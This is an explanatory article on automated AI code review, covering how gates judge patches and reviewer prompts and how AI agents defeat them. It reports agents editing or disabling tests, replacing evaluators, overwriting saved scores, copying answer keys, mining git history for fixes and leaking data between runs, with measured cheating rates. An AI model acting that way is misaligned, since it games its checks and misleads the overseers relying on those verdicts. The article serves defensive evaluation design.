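# Separating the judge from the system under review in automated AI code review

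## What a promotion decision is and what a passing verdict proves

Code review means examining a change to a computer program before the change goes into use. For decades, programmers read each other's changes for mistakes, while automated tests ran the program and compared its output with what someone had written down as correct. AI systems now do much of both the writing and the reviewing. Coding agents, which are language models that can open files, edit them and run commands, write the changes, and other models (or the same one) test them, review them and decide whether they go in. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building a product in which the company's agent, Codex, wrote every line of the application, its tests and the configuration of the automated checks.

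A passing grade under such an arrangement may mean that the code works, but it may also mean that the system that earned it altered the grading, saw the answers, or graded itself.

### From task to merge

An agent starts with a task, such as a bug report. It copies the repository (a project's code and its history), edits some files and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add the edits to the shared version. This triggers automated tests. In the AI review that follows, a model reads the diff (the lines added and removed) and notes what looks wrong. If the test and review results satisfy the project's rules, the change is merged into the shared version and is then released to users.

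At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, each pull request goes to up to seven AI reviewers that specialise in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent then removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts one comment. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the system has handled tens of thousands of changes, and it can approve clean code and block merges.

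The *system under review* is whatever the decision is about, in this case the code change and the agent that wrote it. The *judge* is everything that produces the verdict, which can include tests, scoring code, a reviewing model, a human, or some combination. The *oracle* is the part of the judge that defines the right result, such as a list of expected outputs. *Promotion* is the step that puts the candidate into use, and the *gate* is the rule that allows or blocks promotion based on the evidence it receives. Many judges also use a *holdout*, a set of test cases and answers that the system under review never sees, to measure how it handles unfamiliar cases.

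An AI reviewer's opinion can be purely advisory, or it can help decide whether a change is accepted. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot can now submit an approval that counts toward the number a repository requires, if the repository's owners switch this on. According to GitHub's documentation, that approval is equal to a teammate's and lapses if anyone pushes further edits. The lapse matters because a verdict covers only the exact version the judge examined. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, builds the same rule into the design of a gate, so any modification creates a new candidate and the old verdict no longer applies. Jarmak also divides responsibility for the gate among three owners. The agent owns the proposed change, one controller owns the environment where it runs, and another owns the released version and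 alters it only after an admissible result.

### Code changes and new reviewers

Pipelines of this kind promote two sorts of thing, and an invented case of each will make the difference concrete.

Suppose a shop uses a payment service to charge customers' cards. When the network fails during a charge, the shop's system resends the request, and some customers pay twice. To stop this, a coding agent writes a patch that treats a request as a repeat if the same customer has paid the same amount in the last ten minutes. The patch stops the double charges, but it also blocks the second payment when a customer buys two identical coffees in a row. In this example, the judge consists of the repository's own tests, a few held-out tests and an AI reviewer, and promotion means merging the patch.

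The AI reviewer runs on a prompt, the written instructions that a model receives with each job. The team finds that the reviewer raises too many false alarms, so an agent rewrites the prompt, and the new prompt becomes the system under review. To decide whether it should replace the old one, the team runs both on 200 past code changes, half of which contain a known defect. The team checks that the reviewer still finds the defects as well as raising fewer false alarms, because a bad rewrite can reduce false alarms simply by making the reviewer flag fewer changes of every kind, including defective ones.

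A bad reviewer prompt makes a wrong verdict more likely on every later patch, whereas a bad payment patch damages one service and engineers can revert it.

Promotions of this second sort already run automatically. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which coding agents and AI code reviewers improve side by side. For a fixed period, one frozen reviewer grades every patch while challengers are tested on patches whose acceptance or rejection is already on record. At the end of the period, a challenger replaces the frozen reviewer only if it has outperformed it on that test. For new versions of a coding agent, Jarmak recommends a small "golden set" of completed tasks that the team replays before each release. Such a test evaluates the whole configuration. A result recorded under the model's name alone leaves out the prompt, the tools and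 the retry policy, which are what teams mostly change between releases.

### What a pass is worth

A pass is evidence that a candidate is good only if bad candidates pass less often than good ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, gives the size of the effect. The share of bad candidates among those that pass is

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}$$

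where $P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})$ is the probability of a pass given that the candidate is bad.

In a made-up example, 1,000 candidates arrive, 800 good and 200 bad, and the gate passes 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. That lets through 760 good candidates and 20 bad ones, so 2.6% of the 780 that pass are bad. The gate has cut the bad share from one in five to about one in forty.

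Now suppose that half of the 180 bad candidates the gate would have caught can force a pass, by whatever means. Those 90 get through along with the 20 the gate would have missed anyway, so 110 of the 200 bad candidates pass, or 55%. In the last row of the table, bad candidates pass exactly as often as good ones.

| Bad candidates that pass | Good ones promoted | Bad ones promoted | Total promoted | Bad share of what goes into use |
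|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 760 | 20 | 780 | 2.6% |
| 55% | 760 | 110 | 870 | 12.6% |
| 95% | 760 | 190 | 950 | 20% |

In the last row, the bad share is the same as before the gate ran, so a pass carries no information. But the total promoted rises from 780 to 950 as the gate gets worse, so a team that watches only its pass rate would think things were going well.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the same rule in terms of odds, which makes it easier to remember. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by the pass rate for good candidates divided by the pass rate for bad ones. The odds start at 4 to 1. If 95% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones pass, the ratio is 9.5 and the odds after a pass are 38 to 1. If 55% of bad candidates pass instead, the ratio is about 1.7 and the odds are roughly 7 to 1. Most of the possible improvement comes from rejecting more bad candidates. In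 the first case, passing every good candidate would raise the ratio only from 9.5 to 10, while halving the number of bad candidates that pass would double it.

The ratio also depends on the kind of bad candidates the team receives. If a team measured its 10% on honest mistakes, such as a forgotten edge case, that figure is weak evidence about candidates from an agent that can access the tests.

Iacob and colleagues published real pass rates for their AI reviewers on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, where they could compare each verdict with the benchmark's own test results. One reviewer accepted 92.0% of the patches that passed those tests and 92.0% of the patches that failed them. Of the 201 patches it judged, 25 failed, so about 12.4% were bad both before review and among those it accepted. With only 25 failing patches, the true rate could well be somewhat different. This reviewer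 had been promoted, and its score on the patches with known outcomes was the best of any reviewer up to then. The reviewer that finally replaced it did separate the two groups, accepting 35.0% of passing patches and 20.8% of failing ones. That ratio of about 1.7 is close to the middle row of the table, but the reviewer also rejected nearly two thirds of the passing patches.

### Where the right answer comes from

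"Good" and "bad" in those figures mean that a patch passed or failed the benchmark's tests, and someone had to decide what those tests should expect. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "no". To mark that as correct, a tester has to know that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but for most programs nobody has the answers in advance. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines a "ground truth" that is always right and, outside trivial cases, unknowable. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In the arithmetic above, the 10% of bad candidates that pass are a failure of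 soundness, and the 5% of good ones that do not pass are a failure of completeness.

The gap between passing tests and being correct is often wide. Jarmak cites an experiment in which Liu and colleagues (2023) multiplied the number of tests for a popular set of programming problems by 80, then regraded the same programs from 26 models. The largest drops in success rate were 19 to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had, and the ranking of the models changed. Jarmak advises treating a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness that has survived the tests so far.

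There also isn't always a single right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that two engineers may disagree about what a program ought to do, and that in practice the pull request's author, whether a person or a machine, decides. In the payment case, nobody had written down what counts as a repeated request, so the agent decided.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks had adopted certain monetary statistics as targets and the link between those statistics and inflation had broken down. The familiar wording used here is Strathern's, from 1997, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*,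 distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Either can occur without anyone cheating. If a team tries fifty reviewer prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the 200 stored changes, it has selected partly for a good fit to those 200.

### Three ways to break the link

Three failures do more damage than this kind of drift because they can raise the bad candidates' pass rate most of the way to that of the good candidates.

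An *oracle edit* is a change by the system under review to the tests, scoring code, labels or settings that decide its verdict. The payment agent might alter the test for double charges so that two charges count as correct. The agent that rewrites the reviewer prompt might relabel the stored changes that its prompt gets wrong. The verdict then shows whether the system meets the altered standard, not the original one.

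In a *holdout leak*, held-out cases, answers or detailed results reach the system under review. The oracle is intact and the candidate's answers are correct, but they may be correct only on those cases. A reviewer whose prompt lists the known defects in the 200 stored changes would score very well on them but might find nothing in the next pull request. Even a score alone can leak information about the held-out cases if the system is allowed enough attempts.

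*Self-certification* means treating evidence or approval from the author of a change as sufficient to promote it. Course slides from UT Austin, *Models should verify each other*, give an ordinary example. A user reports that stored data is leaking between customers. The agent edits the code, adds a test, runs the suite and announces that the fix is correct. Nobody has tampered with anything, but if the agent misunderstood the leak, it probably wrote the same misunderstanding into the test, so the bad fix passes. In the payment case, an agent that defines a repeat as "same customer, same amount" will not think to test for the second coffee.

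The same thing can happen when an agent changes itself. In *ModularRSI* (2026), a system that revises an agent's modules, the model is prompted to keep or reject a change described as one it has just made. It sees no scores at that point and has to link the change to a recorded failure. Whether this amounts to self-certification depends on what other checks come between the model's answer and the promotion. Without any, the result can be very poor. Jarmak describes an experiment by Park and Choi (2026) in which an agent reported an improvement in each of 54 rounds, and a gate that relied on those reports accepted all 54. Measurements showed that 56% of the changes had brought no gain or made things worse, and the agent ended up 19% below the best state it had reached. On a task where the judge could check success in the finished product itself, its verdicts matched the measurements.

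## When the system can change its own tests or scoring

An agent can make an oracle edit if it can write to anything the verdict depends on. In the payment example, the most obvious target is the test files, but the agent could also change the settings that select which tests run, the programs those tests start, or the file where the scoring script saves its result. Often all of these are in the folder where the agent works.

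### What a verdict depends on

| Input | What a change to it does to the verdict |
|---|---|
| Test files | Deleting a test, or loosening the condition it checks, lets a fault through. Changing the expected value turns the fault into the required behaviour. |
| Test configuration | The tests look intact, but fewer of them run, or a failure no longer counts. |
| Tools that tests call | A replaced program feeds false results to tests that nobody has touched. |
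| Scoring code | Correct test results turn into a wrong score. |
| Result logs | The gate reads a result that no test produced. Deleting entries also hides what happened from a later audit. |
| Labels | A right answer counts as an error, or a wrong one as right. |
| Rubric | The AI reviewer applies a different standard, or none. |
| Default values in error handling | A missing or unreadable result becomes an ordinary score. |

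Agents have already used several of these routes, sometimes during deliberate audits and sometimes unprompted. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) collects the recorded cases. One agent disabled a failing check in the code it was supposed to fix. Another replaced the whole evaluator with a dummy program that accepts every submission. In another case, an agent replaced a download utility that the test setup later called, and the replacement installed a test runner that always reports success. Comparing the test files before and after would have shown no difference.

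A change can also corrupt the result after the scoring code has run correctly. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a large, mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the computed accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. The tests ran properly and the computed score was correct, but the gate reads the saved 1.0.

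The harness in that title is the software around a model that runs its tools, manages its memory and checks its work. A self-improving agent rewrites this software between rounds, which can also let it change the rule that selects which version to keep and the records that later rounds start from.

Such an agent also has good reasons to edit checks. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, count verification among the four parts of a harness that the agent should be able to rewrite, and describe agents that added a useful check for missing output files before they stopped work. They argue that the agent may change the checks it runs on its own work, but must never control the code that grades it, the audit logs or its own permissions.

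### Tampering, updates and accidents

Suppose the payment tests expect one charge per order, and the agent changes the expected number to two. If it did so because its patch still charges customers twice, that is tampering. But if the shop now lets customers split an order across two cards, two charges are correct and the test had to change. The edit is identical in both cases. The difference is whether someone with authority over the requirement changed it, which the diff doesn't show.

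An agent can also disable tests by accident, without a motive or a new requirement. For example, it might tidy the test folder and leave the payment tests under a name that the test runner doesn't recognise. The runner then skips them, no failure appears, and the patch passes. This is worse in an automatic search than in a one-off change, because the search generates many versions and keeps the ones that score best, so it keeps accidents that raise the score.

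A model's motive for exploiting its scoring is hard to establish from the outside. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. This looks deliberate, because the models showed awareness that users wouldn't want it and disavowed cheating when asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, including evaluation functions they could tamper with. In 72% of the episodes where a model took a shortcut, its written reasoning explicitly justified doing so, often by presenting the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving.

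Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if a comparison of the code before and after shows that it broke an obligation, for example that a saved score must match the computed one. They leave motive out of the definition. This seems right for a gate, since a pass from an altered judge is equally unreliable whatever the reason for the alteration. Motive matters afterwards, when the team decides whether to distrust the agent or fix a bug in the pipeline.

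### The placeholder that won

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an accident that a selection step rewarded. It is a single-author field report on several months of running loops that automatically improve prompts in production use. It covers ten test suites, nine in legal and commercial document review and one in code quality. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, all the models came from one family, and the systems are internal, so outsiders can't rerun them. The percentages may not carry over to other systems, but the mechanisms probably do, because they don't depend on anything unusual.

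In the code-quality suite, an AI reviewer rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. Senior engineers had already scored 15 of the suite's 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them had scored the rest. Another model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the reviewer's instructions, and the loop kept whichever version came closest to these reference scores. In an early prototype, the reviewer's ratings were off by 0.96 points on average.

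The optimizer then proposed a version of the prompt that replaced the entire rubric with a short placeholder. Without a rubric, the reviewer answered in loose prose without any of the expected rating fields. The parser, which extracts ratings from the reply, failed, and its error handling silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate promoted the prompt.

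A reviewer with no rubric can come closer to the human scores by giving every repository a 3, because average error measures only distance and 3 is in the middle of the scale. For example, if engineers rate five repositories 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, a generous reviewer that gives them 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 has errors of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which average 1.6. Giving every repository a 3 produces errors of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1.0. The generous reviewer has the larger average error even though it rates the two best repositories highest, while a constant score doesn't distinguish between repositories at all. If every reply in Wahi's run fell back to the default of 3, then 0.92 was the average distance of the reference scores from 3, and the original reviewer had been doing slightly worse than a constant.

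Wahi writes that a human audit caught the mistake, but a later table in the same paper lists the incident among the rejections made by automatic checks. Every component had worked as its programmers specified. A default rating is a sensible way to stop one bad reply from crashing a long run, and nobody had thought of it as part of the scoring.

Treating an unreadable reply as a failure of the candidate would fix this, but it can also reject good edits. In another of Wahi's cases, a rewritten prompt made an agent return correct findings as a list, where the scoring script expected a single object. The script crashed, which either gave a sound edit a score of zero or halted the whole run. Still, this is the less serious error, because a wrongly rejected prompt only means another attempt, while the silent score of 3 promoted a reviewer that had no standard at all. Wahi's later design tries out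 each edit before any model grades it, and rejects the edit if the prompt no longer parses or its promised output format has changed.

### How a search multiplies a judge's errors

A default value also caused the second case. Human reviewers had marked whether contract clauses violated policy, and a program converted their feedback into labels. If a record lacked a particular piece of text, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. The default labelled one agreement compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses.

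The agent under review correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and counted the report as a false alarm. A single use of that judge would have produced one wrong mark, but here an optimizer was using the marks to revise the agent's prompt. It treated the correct report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

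People often expect errors in a judge to cancel out over many cases, and for an average they may. If $n$ independent measurements each have a random error of typical size $\sigma$, the error of their average shrinks to about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A search doesn't take the average, though. It takes the maximum. Write the measured score of candidate $i$ as

$$s_i = q_i + e_i$$

where $q_i$ is its true quality and $e_i$ the judge's error. The candidate with the highest $s_i$ tends to have a high $q_i$ and also a high $e_i$. If fifty candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's error is on average about $2.2\sigma$ in its own favour.

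For the fifty reviewer prompts tried on 200 stored changes, this bias is about six percentage points. If each prompt's true accuracy is 80%, chance alone moves a score on 200 cases by about 2.8 points, and 2.2 times that is roughly 6. The true figure would be lower because all fifty prompts are scored on the same cases, so their chance errors partly overlap. Trying more prompts increases the bias.

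Wrong labels are worse than random error because they push every candidate in the same direction. Several of Wahi's compliance suites have 17 cases, so one case is worth almost six points. If one label in such a suite is inverted and no other case tests the same rule, every edit that removes the rule gains those points and loses nothing. A loop that keeps any edit that doesn't lower the score will keep the deletion and build on it in the next round.

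An optimizer can also find and exploit a judge's existing weaknesses without the help of a bug. In one suite, the judge favoured certain standard phrases. Wahi's optimizer left the judge unchanged but rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation contained those phrases. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more accurately than before.

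Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether searches accumulate damage of this kind, using the published records of five systems. One was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of versions to branch from. An AI auditor read every change and reported at least one case of tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations. Across the five systems, the rate ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and one other long-running system, edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents, 80 to 100 iterations later. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents carried 3.5 such edits on average.

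These rates are uncertain because the auditor makes mistakes. In trials on planted edits, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag nearly half of all clean iterations. The real false alarm rate should be lower, because the harmless planted edits closely imitated tampering and ordinary edits are probably easier to clear. The persistence result doesn't establish that the tampering *caused* an agent to win, because a bad edit can survive alongside a useful one. But it does mean that a search won't reliably remove such edits on its own.

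### How often agents do it

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating on tests in *ImpossibleBench* by taking programming tasks from two public benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written specification. In one variant, a single expected value is wrong, for example 5 where the specification gives 4. In the other, the tests include both the wrong value and the right one, so no legitimate program can pass both. They instructed agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flawed test. An agent that follows these instructions scores 0%, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

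On tasks drawn from real repositories, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the single-value variants and 54% of the contradictory ones. On short, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the single-value variants. Some agents edited the tests, while others changed how comparisons determined equality, made a function return different values on successive calls, or recognised the test's input and returned the expected value. On the contradictory repository tasks, Anthropic's Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of the cheating runs, while GPT-5 regularly used all four methods. Protecting the test files would therefore have stopped most of Claude's cheating but less of GPT-5's.

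The wording of the instructions also greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On the contradictory short problems, it cheated in 92% of cases under a looser prompt and in 1% under the strictest one.

Those models are now more than a year old, and the best current ones cheat much less. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, published rates for recent models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The tracker measures "reward hacking", which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes as exploiting loopholes to score well without completing the task. That category is much broader than oracle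 edits, since an agent can exploit a loophole without changing the tests or the scoring.

The earlier made-up gate, with 800 good and 200 bad candidates, gives a sense of scale if we assume that the bad candidates it would have caught force a pass at the rates Gray Swan measured.

| Model | Cheating rate | Bad candidates that pass | Bad share of what goes into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheating | 0% | 10% | 2.6% |
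| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 66.5% | 14.9% |

Cheating matters much less than the gate's ordinary misses at 0.8%, but it cancels most of the gate's benefit at 62.8%. The assumption is crude, because many real tasks offer no opportunity to cheat, and an attempt can fail.

Rates also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios and on what counts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1% rate as Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's results, but it cheats 11% of the time on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which is the lowest rate of any model there. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it leaves the task's permitted scope or breaks an explicit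 rule. It uses an AI monitor to find such actions and treats its rates as lower bounds, since the monitor can miss some.

Everyday coding is harder to study because researchers don't set up opportunities for the agent to misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to look for sessions in which an agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. The judges found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset and 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce, so the setting matters as well as the model.

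*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories and compared those with traces of a coding agent to the rest. Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, the pull requests with agent involvement added tests more often. They modified existing tests less often (odds 0.70 to 0.76 times those of the human pull requests) and deleted tests less often (0.51 to 0.77 times). One might expect more deletions if agents routinely removed inconvenient tests.

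This is mildly reassuring, but the study covers only merged work, so it excludes attempts that reviewers rejected. A count of modified tests also doesn't distinguish weaker tests from stronger ones.

### When the tests really do have to change

Forbidding agents to touch tests would prevent many oracle edits, but also a good deal of normal work. In a typical repository in Milanese and colleagues' data, about 22% of agent-supported pull requests that change both tests and product code modify an existing test of that code. Most of those edits are probably fine, though some may be bad.

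*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages. A developer changed how the library indents certain elements when it prints a page. Three tests failed because they expected the old layout. Another still passed, but only because it stripped out line breaks before comparing, so it could no longer detect a mistake in the new layout. The developer corrected the failing tests, rewrote the one that still passed, and added a test for the new behaviour.

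An agent without permission to edit tests couldn't have completed that change, but permission alone isn't enough. Shang and colleagues built 314 tasks of this kind and asked seven combinations of agent and model to find the tests that needed attention. All seven scored between 45.7% and 49.4% on F1, a measure that combines how many of the affected tests an agent finds with how many of its picks are right. The average was about 36% for tests that still passed but did not check the new behaviour. The agents ran the tests and repaired those that failed, so they often missed tests that kept passing. An agent allowed to edit tests freely therefore mostly edits the ones that block its change. Those edits most need checking at a gate, even when all of them are honest.

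A workable rule needs an exception for changed requirements, and the agent must not be able to grant itself that exception. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) applies such a rule to sequences of past changes by human developers. The tests for each change must fail before the change and pass after it. All earlier tests must keep passing, except those that check behaviour a later developer change intentionally redefines.

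A gate can work the same way if it first runs the *old* tests on the new code. Each old test that fails then needs a stated change in the requirements that explains the failure. In the jsoup case, the developer's description of the change explains all three failures. In the payment case, moving from one charge to two requires the shop to decide to allow split payments, and the agent can't make that decision. The agent can still write the new test, but someone else has to accept it, and permissions on the protected files determine who can. This procedure deals with only part of the problem, because the old tests won't expose a test that passes for the wrong reason.

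Agents also need an acceptable option when they believe a test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues let them flag the task for a human and stop. On the contradictory repository tasks, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced honest performance, but making them read-only blocked edits without that loss. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that simple hardening of the environment cut exploits by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, with no loss of task success. These results suggest that restrictions sacrifice little performance when the requirements stay fixed. They are weaker evidence about ordinary development, where the requirements change.

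Even repairs by the people in charge of the tests change scores. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, corrected faulty tasks and released the result as version 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that when 19 agents ran on both versions, their ranking stayed much the same but individual scores changed meaningfully. A new score on the repaired tests therefore can't be compared with an old score on the unrepaired ones. If the team in the reviewer example corrects some labels among its 200 stored changes, it has to score the current reviewer again before comparing the new prompt with it. Otherwise the new prompt may score higher just because the labels were corrected.

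## How held-out answers reach the system being judged

A holdout leak is harder to notice than an oracle edit because it leaves the judge unchanged. An agent that looked up an answer submits the same text as one that worked it out, and gets the same score.

### Answer files in the workspace

In Wahi's early runs, agents could read files and worked in folders where earlier evaluations had saved their results, including the expected answers. An agent that found a task ambiguous searched its folder, opened the saved results and copied the answer. In its recorded reasoning, the agent stated that it would output the exact string from the answer key.

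On a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases, runs with access to answer files passed every case. After Wahi deleted the saved results and removed the file tools, the pass rate fell to 68.1% (32 cases). Five other suites showed the same pattern.

| Suite | Cases | Answer files in reach | Clean sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
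| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

The leak inflates the score most where the agent is weakest. With the leak, an agent that fails almost two thirds of its cases looks identical to one that fails one in nine. A badly written case in the contract suite exposed the problem. Its answer key required the agent to flag a full stop as a fatal violation. No agent would reach that answer by honestly reviewing the contract, so a pass meant that something was wrong. Teams can deliberately plant such canary cases to detect leaks.

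The agent had neither tools nor access to the answers in the clean runs, and the missing tools may account for part of the gap. Wahi records four cases that timed out without tools because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file first. But missing tools can't explain how the other runs passed an impossible case.

### Fixes in the repository's history

Most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Version history is a particular problem for SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that gives agents real bug reports from open-source projects and grades their patches with hidden tests. Each task resets the project's files to just before the developers fixed the bug. But Git, the program that stores the project's history, may still hold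 the later versions, where an agent can read the fix with an ordinary command.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports this leak first in SWE-bench and later in the newer SWE-Bench Pro. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) adds Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. It also cites a report by the code-editor company Cursor, which found that one frontier model achieved most of its successes by recovering the existing fix. When Cursor blocked access to the history and the web, the model's score dropped substantially.

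*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes this from training-data contamination, in which a model memorised the fix before the test began. A team can remove the history but not a model's memory of the fix. The paper's test for measuring the damage is to run agents once with the later history and once without it, keeping the working files identical. If the score drops without the history by more than runs normally vary, the agents were using it.

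*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for eight models on 300 tasks. The benchmark's preparation code had cleaned the history of Python projects, but for projects in other languages it had only removed the link to the online copy. After a proper cleanup, none of the eight models scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, or 24 tasks, while Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. The smallest of these drops could be chance, but the spread means the leak can distort a comparison between models as well as raise their scores.

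A company that tests on its own past work has the same problem. In the reviewer example, someone probably fixed most of the known defects in later commits (saved sets of edits). A reviewer that can search the full repository can find a fix and use it to report the defect, without having detected the defect in the code under review.

One response is to forbid the agent from reading the Git history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes tests that disallow two Git commands for doing so. Where an agent's settings can't block them, the researchers search the log after the run and count any otherwise successful attempt that used either one as a failure. The ban covers only those two commands, and Git has other ways to display the same information.

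Deleting the commit history is safer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a setup that replaces the history with a single commit containing the faulty version. In a trial that kept the full history, an agent decided to look for the original fix before editing any code. Keeping only the older history would preserve useful context about why the code looks as it does, but when a bug has come back after an earlier repair, an old commit may already contain the answer.

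### Other runs, memory and the network

Agents can also get material from each other. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, improve a program without supervision. The program uses speech-recognition transcripts to identify which Quran verses people recited. An agent edits its solution, runs a scoring script, and keeps the edit if the error score falls. Each agent did this three times in each of two experiments.

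During the second experiment, one Codex run used a Git worktree, a separate working folder that shares its history database with the main copy. Through that database, it read the first experiment's logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution on another branch. Twice, Claude runs saved notes to "future runs on this repo" in their own long-term memory without being asked. No later run picked up the notes, but only because the researchers never reused a folder path. The instructions hadn't forbidden reading the shared history or saving notes.

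Reading a sibling run's unfinished solution spoils the comparison, even though it isn't an answer key. Three runs that copy from each other give fewer than three independent results, and an answer that leaks to one can reach them all. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and repeated them in fresh copies of the project with one commit, no sibling branches and no test data on disk.

The first experiment leaked answers more directly. It had no holdout, and whenever a program got a recording wrong, the failure report printed the expected verses. Codex's final programs each contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One of Codex's programs also mapped a single garbled transcript to its answer. Codex's error score was less than a tenth of Claude's.

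For the second experiment, Askarbekuly and colleagues held out 107 of the 258 recordings, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the holdout, and isolated the runs. The hard-coded verse numbers disappeared. In their conclusion, they attribute this to "one paragraph of disclosure", but in their analysis they note that they made all four changes at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. Two of the changes made memorising useless, and those probably did more than the disclosure.

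On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs had an average error of 0.085 on the two main measures, compared with 0.121 for Claude's. Codex had memorised answers in the first experiment, but its programs generalised better than Claude's in the second. So although a leak makes a score unreliable, it doesn't necessarily mean the candidate is bad.

Askarbekuly and colleagues draw five design rules from these incidents:

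- Hold out data that the agent's loop never touches, and have the experimenters score the final program on it.
- Let failure reports show inputs and predictions, but never the right answers.
- Isolate runs by how the environment is built, since instructions alone leave the channels open.
- Check the agent's own memory, settings and account for anything that carries over between runs.
- Report the parts of a score separately, and write down predictions before the runs.

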